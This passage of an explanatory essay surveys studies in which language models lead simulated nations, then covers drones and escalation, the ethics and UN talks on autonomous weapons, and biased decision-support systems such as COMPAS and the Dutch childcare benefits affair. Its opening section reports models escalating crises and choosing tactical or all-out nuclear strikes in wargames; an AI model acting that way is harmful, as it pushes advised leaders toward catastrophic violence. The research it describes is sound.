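Researchers can't run a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary ones. Among the early studies, later work most often builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

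All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. They tended to build up their armed forces even in the scenario that began without a conflict. But nuclear attacks were rare among the models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario. The share was 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, but that version is not representative of the models companies sell.

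Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the model's average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their results also suggest that a model's tendency to escalate is easy to change, so a hawkish official could presumably increase it with a sentence or two, perhaps without realising it.

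*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

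At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of the scenarios could explain some of the difference.

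Jensen and colleagues got much less alarming results with a different design. They asked eight models to choose among fixed responses to 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

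Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted whole games, which had about 31 decisions each, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each of 31 independent decisions had a 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of all games (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%). That is still well short of 95%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as opponents who provoke one another, deadlines, and a game that somebody has to win.

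The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models are much less likely to advise a nuclear attack when asked to give their reasoning in Japanese instead of English. A model whose advice on nuclear war depends on the language of its reasoning is a poor adviser, even if its average answer is moderate.

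These experiments cannot show how likely a real war is. The models face no consequences for their choices and may treat the exercise as a game to win. The models tested are also older than those on sale in December 2026. An army would probably adapt a model before using it, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that retraining may not remove the tendencies of commercial models, because entrenched associations are hard to unlearn.

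More importantly, these simulations leave out the person the model would advise. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The realistic danger is that they influence the people who do. To measure that influence, the simulations would need human decision-makers, some with an AI adviser and some without. The aircraft-identification studies were designed this way, but their participants only had to judge pictures of aeroplanes. For now, the simulations are better evidence that language models are unreliable strategic advisers than that they would cause a nuclear war.

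### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Leaders who can fight without risking their own people may fight more often. They face fewer objections at home and no televised funerals, so they send machines on missions where they would not have sent a crew. More missions mean more encounters with the other side's forces, any of which could escalate.

But each encounter may also be less dangerous. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. According to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), the responses differed because a state that loses a machine rather than a crew is less angry and feels less need to deter the next attack. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in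 it.

Lin-Greenberg tested this by giving groups of national security professionals a scenario in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft. Some groups were told that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, Lin-Greenberg reported in War on the Rocks, and survey experiments with military officers supported the finding. This is better evidence than a single wargame because only the type of aircraft differed between the groups.

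Whether drones reduce the overall risk depends on how many incidents they cause and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose crewed aircraft would cause 10 incidents, each with a 4% chance of leading to serious fighting, while drones would cause 30, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of serious clashes would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, even though each incident would be less likely to escalate. Drones lower the total only if they reduce the risk per incident by a larger factor than they increase the number of incidents. Lin-Greenberg expects drones both to make the use of force more frequent and to limit escalation, but the wargames measured only how people respond after a loss.

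The drones in those games were remotely piloted, and the players were responding to the loss of a machine. If an autonomous weapon mistakenly kills another country's soldiers, that country is responding to deaths, and the government that sent the weapon may not be able to explain why it fired. Lin-Greenberg's finding is therefore weak evidence of how countries would respond to mistaken attacks, except where the target is itself a drone.

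The other main argument for these weapons is that more accurate strikes should kill fewer bystanders and so give the other side less reason to retaliate. This is true of each strike, but an army that finds targets faster may also strike many more of them, as American forces did in Iran. Accuracy also doesn't help if the software chooses the wrong target.

People also choose wrong targets. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Better use of automation might have saved those lives, but this would only have required software that could block an attack, or at least force the crew to reconsider it. Software that can do only this is not an autonomous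 weapon, because it cannot start an attack, so armed forces could use it even under a ban.

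## Is it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and why is there no treaty?

Even if autonomous weapons never started or widened a war, using them to kill people might still be wrong. Critics argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths these weapons cause, that the weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill, and that they can't follow the laws of war. The arguments about responsibility and law mostly justify a ban until the technology improves, while the argument from dignity would justify a permanent one.

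### Who answers for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly, and if it learns from experience, they couldn't have foreseen what it would learn. The commanding officer ordered the mission but couldn't have predicted that the aircraft would choose that target. The aircraft chose it, but a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, and compares them to child soldiers, who can act unpredictably and aren't fully to blame for what they do.

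The usual reply is that the officer is responsible, because releasing a weapon without knowing what it will attack is reckless, and the law can punish recklessness. This reply works well for today's simpler weapons. An officer who launches a Harpy, for example, knows that it will attack a radar transmitter.

The harder case is a weapon that works properly on a thousand missions and then fails in a way no one could have foreseen. The officer wasn't reckless, so punishing them would be scapegoating. But armies already accept that some deaths in war are accidents, such as when a well-maintained missile goes off course, and the state can still compensate the victims. That seems a reasonable way to treat rare faults, as long as armies don't come to treat every bad decision by their software as one.

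A UN draft text on these weapons included the principle that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. This rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't solve Sparrow's problem, because it doesn't make it any fairer to blame the officer or the programmers. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the principle but told delegates in March that real responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

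### Is it undignified to die by classification?

In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to declare moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. He argued that a person should deliberate before taking a life, and that a machine that kills on its own treats its victim as an object. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had argued a year earlier that the decision to kill resembles a court's judgment. In his view, a trial requires a human judge even if a computer could predict the verdict, because someone has to consider the particular case and understand what is at stake for the accused.

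A drone might be programmed to fire at anyone its software rates as more than 90% likely to be a fighter. If it rates a man carrying a long object at 93%, it fires at him without any person having considered whether to kill him, and that is true even if he was a fighter.

Much ordinary warfare has the same feature. A gun crew that shells a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there, and a soldier who kills out of hatred doesn't obviously show a victim more respect than software would. Heyns's supporters can point to a real difference, though it is smaller than talk of "killer robots" suggests. The gun crew at least decides to attack a particular place at a particular time, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon may approve only a description, and the weapon later kills whoever fits it.

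The argument also has the uncomfortable consequence that autonomous weapons should be forbidden even if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers would kill 50 civilians while clearing a town and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Anyone who would still forbid the weapons has to believe that human deliberation matters more than those 40 lives. Some people do believe this, just as some reject torture even when it would save lives. Others think only the civilians' chance of survival matters.

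### Can a machine apply the laws of war?

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has three main tests for an attack.

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to spare civilians and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
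- Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to protect civilians, including checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Software can learn what a tank looks like, but civilians are much harder to recognise because their status depends on their role and conduct. A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep, and a fighter crawling along a ditch may be wounded or looking for a better position. Judging proportionality is harder still because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. No formula can convert the destruction of a bridge into an acceptable number of civilian deaths, and the bridge may lose its military value within an hour if the enemy retreats another way.

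But the weapon doesn't have to apply every test itself, because an officer can apply them before launch if they know enough about where the weapon will go and what it will find there. If a drone will spend 20 minutes searching a small area of open sea for warships, the officer can judge the danger to civilians almost as well as with an ordinary missile. But if it will search a city for a week, that judgement will be out of date long before the drone attacks. The legal objection is therefore very strong against some uses of autonomous weapons and weak against others.

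The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. They can wait to be sure of a target, since losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier, and they could report war crimes they saw. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. The Russian government made a similar argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

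Arkin compares today's soldiers with machines that might exist in the future. Soldiers can also refuse an order to massacre civilians, whereas a government with autonomous weapons would only have to change their settings. Software that could reliably recognise an unlawful attack could simply block soldiers from carrying one out, as it might have done aboard the USS Vincennes. Arkin has supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons can meet legal standards, but opposes a permanent ban.

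### What would perfect accuracy settle?

If a weapon never misidentified a target, the argument from distinction would no longer apply. Neither would most of Sparrow's argument, because the officer would know what the weapon was going to attack, and it would be fair to hold the officer responsible. The problem of proportionality would partly remain, because knowing that the man in a doorway is a fighter doesn't settle whether killing him justifies the danger to the family behind him.

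The argument from dignity would still fully hold, since it doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. It is the only one of the three that clearly supports a permanent ban. But it applies only to weapons that kill people. A Patriot battery that shoots down a missile violates nobody's dignity, even if its operators do very little. People who worry mainly about errors have more reason to want a moratorium than a permanent ban, with a demanding test for ending it, unless they also think faster weapons would make escalation more likely.

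### Meaningful human control and the two-tier approach

Many governments and campaigners try to answer all these objections by calling for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require the person who orders an attack to understand what the weapon will do in the circumstances, limit its targets, area and duration, and be able to intervene where possible.

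On this view, a person can have control without approving every shot. An officer who sends a weapon to a small area for a few minutes may have more control than an operator who gets a few seconds to confirm each of a hundred recommendations. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes the operator's approval a much weaker check than it appears.

The United States has instead preferred to require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase in a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon free to decide that very little judgement is enough for a particular weapon.

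The two-tier approach turns these ideas into rules. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second permits the rest under restrictions. States can agree on this structure but disagree about almost all of its contents. If the first tier contains only weapons that can't be used lawfully now, it would make the law clearer but forbid nothing new, because armies already may not use weapons that can't distinguish civilians from fighters.

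The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants the first tier to contain two bans. One covers weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a drone that keeps learning in the field and changes what it treats as a target. The other covers weapons that target people. In a working paper in August, the ICRC (2026) again called for that second ban and for limits on what the remaining weapons may attack. It has also proposed limits on how long those weapons operate, over what area and in what situations, and supervision by a person who can switch them off.

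The second ban is more radical because it would apply even to an accurate weapon. Oddly, it would forbid a drone that targets soldiers on foot but not necessarily one that targets tanks, although the second drone would also kill people without anyone having considered them. The best defence of this boundary is that civilians rarely drive tanks, while a soldier on foot can surrender by raising his hands or become a civilian by taking off his uniform. That is a good reason to treat the two drones differently, but it comes from the law on distinction rather than the argument from dignity.

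### How did states reach an agreed text?

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023, they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so governments that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the content.

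The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as they debated it. By November 2024, the text described human control and judgement as essential (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A year later, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text (Varella 2025, *Make It or Break It*).

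Even the definition took years to negotiate. The draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The word "identify" was controversial. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks to count, a manufacturer could leave identification to a separate system and argue that the weapon was outside the rules.

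Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes other disputes over the draft in January. The draft would have let armies acquire prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions, but critics noted that the draft omitted that treaty's reporting duties. Some participants also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people, and complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon is lawful.

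The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements the following week:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system;
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law, including how people are to exercise them;
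- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

His summary didn't mention a ban on weapons that target people.

The description of the weapons is broad in one respect, because it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch explained this before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape the description by selling an autonomous drone as a surveillance aircraft that can also attack.

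The description is also narrower because it distinguishes between officers picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and giving the weapon a category and letting it find targets that fit. A drone that attacks five tanks an officer has marked on a screen would apparently fall outside the description, while one ordered to attack any tank in the valley would fall inside it. This roughly matches the argument from dignity, which objects to approving a type of target instead of a particular one.

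Governments left the meeting with different views of what they had agreed. Turkey said the word "must" in several paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews, only restated duties that each state already had. It also said that human control didn't mean constant, direct control, and that the text shouldn't become the basis for a treaty. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was "quite below our expectations". It still wanted to use the text to start negotiations, and warned that more discussion without that aim wouldn't resolve the remaining issues.

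### What did each side want in November?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding protocol. Support for binding rules was broad. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), although that count included states that were merely open to negotiating, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

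The main military powers wanted less, but they didn't all want the same thing. The table combines their September statements with accounts of the conference, including those from Politico and NPR collected in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| State or group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| The seven-state bloc | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
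| Germany | An "international instrument", without insisting on a binding protocol |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate within the CCW with broad support; diplomats said it resisted binding rules |
| China | Further development of rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| United States | Five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW, but no new restrictions or prohibitions |

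China's position is the hardest to interpret. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them very narrowly, for example as weapons that no one can switch off once they have started. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could support a ban in principle without giving up much.

Russia made the most use of the consensus rule. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally to avoid its veto. By Friday evening, the official deadline, they were discussing a draft that asked states only to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

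The rule gave opponents of a treaty a large advantage. The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the group could not have continued if the conference had ended without agreement. Supporters of a treaty would have lost three years of momentum, and governments that opposed one would still have been free to build the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, warned that the delegates couldn't leave "with empty hands". In the final hours, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their demands.

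But a total failure in Geneva would have given other states a good reason to take the subject to another forum, which Russia had said in September would be counterproductive. This may be why Russia accepted a mandate that goes further than its stated position.

### Was the result progress or collapse?

Under the new mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. States will decide only then whether the instrument should be binding. The mandate doesn't refer to a legally binding one, and the group may recommend a voluntary framework.

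Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The praise has some basis, because the new mandate is for the instrument itself rather than just its elements. It also sets a date and is firmer than the wording delegates were considering on Friday evening.

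Campaigners considered the decision a failure. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. States will miss that deadline without having formally started to negotiate.

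The pessimistic reading is more convincing about a ban. Two more years of drafting may improve the text, but Russia and the United States will still have a veto in 2028, and neither has suggested that better drafting would change its position. If they want any agreement, the most likely result is a voluntary document or a protocol that repeats existing law. Either could still help, for instance by getting more governments to review new weapons properly, but it probably wouldn't forbid an accurate weapon that targets people.

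### Could other states go ahead without the military powers?

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded states that if they failed to agree on a mandate by consensus, they could use the CCW's own procedure for proposals. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of the parties can have a conference called to consider it. But the conference has to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the original convention, without a vote. Opponents would therefore insist on consensus again, and the majority might get a conference but no protocol.

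The UN General Assembly can get around this because it decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to countries outside the CCW. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

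These votes show wide concern, but they don't commit the 156 states to signing a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and the Assembly has so far sent the subject back to the CCW talks in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted in December, asked the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" and put the subject on the agenda of the session that began in September 2026. A majority in the Assembly could open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states could negotiate outside the UN, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions.

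Some governments have long resisted any such move. The UN General Assembly first debated a resolution on these weapons in 2023. According to its record, one delegation said the draft was aimed at "undermining" the expert group, which it called the "only and best forum". The complaint has some basis, since negotiations elsewhere would take diplomats and attention away from Geneva. But it is less persuasive from governments that also use the consensus rule to block negotiations there.

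Without a veto, states could write a much stronger treaty. They could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and define human control precisely enough for a court to apply. Members could stop their companies from exporting components for prohibited weapons and their banks from financing such weapons. A treaty might also affect countries that never signed it. For example, if an American ally joined, it would have to decide whether its soldiers could take part in operations that used prohibited weapons, and the United States might change its plans to keep that ally's help.

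The obvious weakness is that the treaty wouldn't bind the countries most likely to use the weapons. Many members would be giving up weapons they had no plans to build, while Russia, the United States and Israel carried on. The treaty would do very little to prevent two automated forces from escalating a crisis, because the states most likely to have such forces would be outside it. A country with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty would also have a strong reason not to join.

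A separate treaty therefore addresses the moral objections better than the danger of war. A government that thinks it wrong to kill people on the basis of a machine's classification can refuse to do it or help others do it, whatever Russia decides. But preventing a war between automated armies requires the agreement of the countries that have them, so a government that mainly fears such a war has more reason to keep negotiating in Geneva, even with a poor chance of success.

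States could combine the two routes by using the next two years to improve the text, then taking it elsewhere if Russia or the United States blocks it in 2028. But by then, more armies may depend on the weapons. Activists say drones that choose their own targets have already carried out attacks in a few conflicts, though armies haven't yet adopted them widely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

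## How can decision-support systems entrench discrimination?

Governments and companies use software to score welfare claimants for fraud, defendants for their risk of reoffending and job applicants for suitability, usually leaving the formal decision to a person. A biased score can affect every applicant in a country, far more people than one prejudiced official could mistreat. Decisions based on the score can also create records that later seem to justify it, so discrimination may become hard to undo.

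### Bias in the records

Decision-support software learns from past cases which features went with which outcome. Ideally, the recorded outcome would be the truth, such as whether a claimant committed fraud, but developers usually have only somebody's decision, such as whether an inspector accused the claimant of fraud. If the inspectors were unfair, the software learns to predict their unfair decisions. Researchers call this label bias because the recorded outcome of each case is known as its label.

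Unequal checking can cause label bias even if every accusation is correct. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each contain 50 people whose claims are wrong. If inspectors check a random 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and catch every error among the people they check, they will find on average 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. A model trained on these results that counts every other claim as correct will rate the first group four times as risky as the second.

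Deleting ethnicity from the files doesn't solve this, because other facts, called proxies, can stand in for it. To find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents, DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Students with a migration background matched the risk profile more often, and Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) treats the practice as discrimination. Proxies can also help predict fraud, so removing them all may make the software less accurate. And an auditor who doesn't know people's backgrounds can't check whether the software treats groups differently.

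### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find there, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

Imagine a town with two areas, A and B, and one patrol. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

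Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area, but the urn starts with three red balls and one black one. Over 1,000 days, the police can expect to patrol A 750 times and find 75 crimes there, against 25 in B. These records seem to show that A has three times as much crime, though both areas have the same crime rate, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the error. In any single town, A's long-run share of patrols is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting balls, here Beta(3, 1), so A has a 7/8 chance (1 − 0.5³) of ending up with more than half the patrols.

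If the chance is instead 10% in A and 11% in B, the process eventually sends every patrol to B. When the urn holds *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the probability that the next ball added is black is

0.11*b* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*)

B's advantage compounds because more black balls bring more patrols, which bring more black balls. But the proof doesn't show how fast this happens. If the areas started with equal records, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold (9¹¹) before B received 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, as real products do.

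Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with drug-crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. In one comparison, the police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest area and 7 in a randomly chosen area, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area. Assigning patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of officers there, but the urn model ended up sending nearly all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

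The proposed fix is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If the police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rate rather than the number of patrols, since 90% × 10% equals 10% × 90%. This worked in the simulations, but it assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers stop and search more people per patrol in A than in B, the bias remains.

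### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with accurate records and no feedback, developers would have to decide what counts as fair. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk score as white defendants who didn't reoffend. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

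Both were right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group with a 50% reoffending rate | Group with a 30% reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|
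| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| People it flags wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

Someone who would never reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false high-risk rating in the first group. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, then

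False-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool's flags are equally accurate for two groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the tool's false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags, must also differ between them. The developers could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 13% without missing more reoffenders, but only if flags in that group became correct about 84% of the time. A flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

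Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If scores match actual probabilities within each group, a group's average score must equal its reoffending rate, *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

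These results don't show that COMPAS was fair. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, but the records include only offences the police found out about. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference is label bias, and a tool that predicted the records perfectly would reproduce it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

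The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a family can end up owing money. In 2013, it began using a "risk classification model" to find claims that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, mainly from official investigations.

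The model's developers compared past claims that officials had judged correct with those that officials had judged incorrect. The model gave each new claim points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government argued that this didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but that defence was weak because foreigners scored differently for being foreign. The authority approved low-scoring claims automatically. It sent the highest-scoring claims to officials and stopped those families' payments at once. The officials couldn't see why a claim had scored highly, but they could label the parent a fraudster.

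Harsh rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. A family could have to repay everything it had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

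Officials also discriminated without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Wrongful accusations had begun years before 2013, and Amnesty International doesn't attribute all the harm to the software. Under the same rules, picking claims at random would still have ruined families, but it wouldn't have singled out foreigners.

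The number of victims is uncertain. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as harmed, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for redress, rejected that figure in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), explaining that the surviving records show only that the authority sent standard letters, not whether or how parents replied. She refuses to reassess every case to settle the question.

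The error took years to correct, partly because nobody could see it. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, but the scandal became widely known only in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

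Redress has also been slow. A quick initial check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a fuller review later accepted as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. By the end of 2025, the government had spent about €6.9 billion on redress. It had missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts had set for its decisions. It has since replaced one route to additional damages that would have taken another 10 to 20 years, and aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. But in September the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

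Money can't repair all of the damage. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that some affected families had their children taken into care, and that the government has decided for now not to reassess all of those cases, despite promising to. On 25 November, a court in The Hague published a judgment holding the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

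### A bias in American health care that researchers could fix

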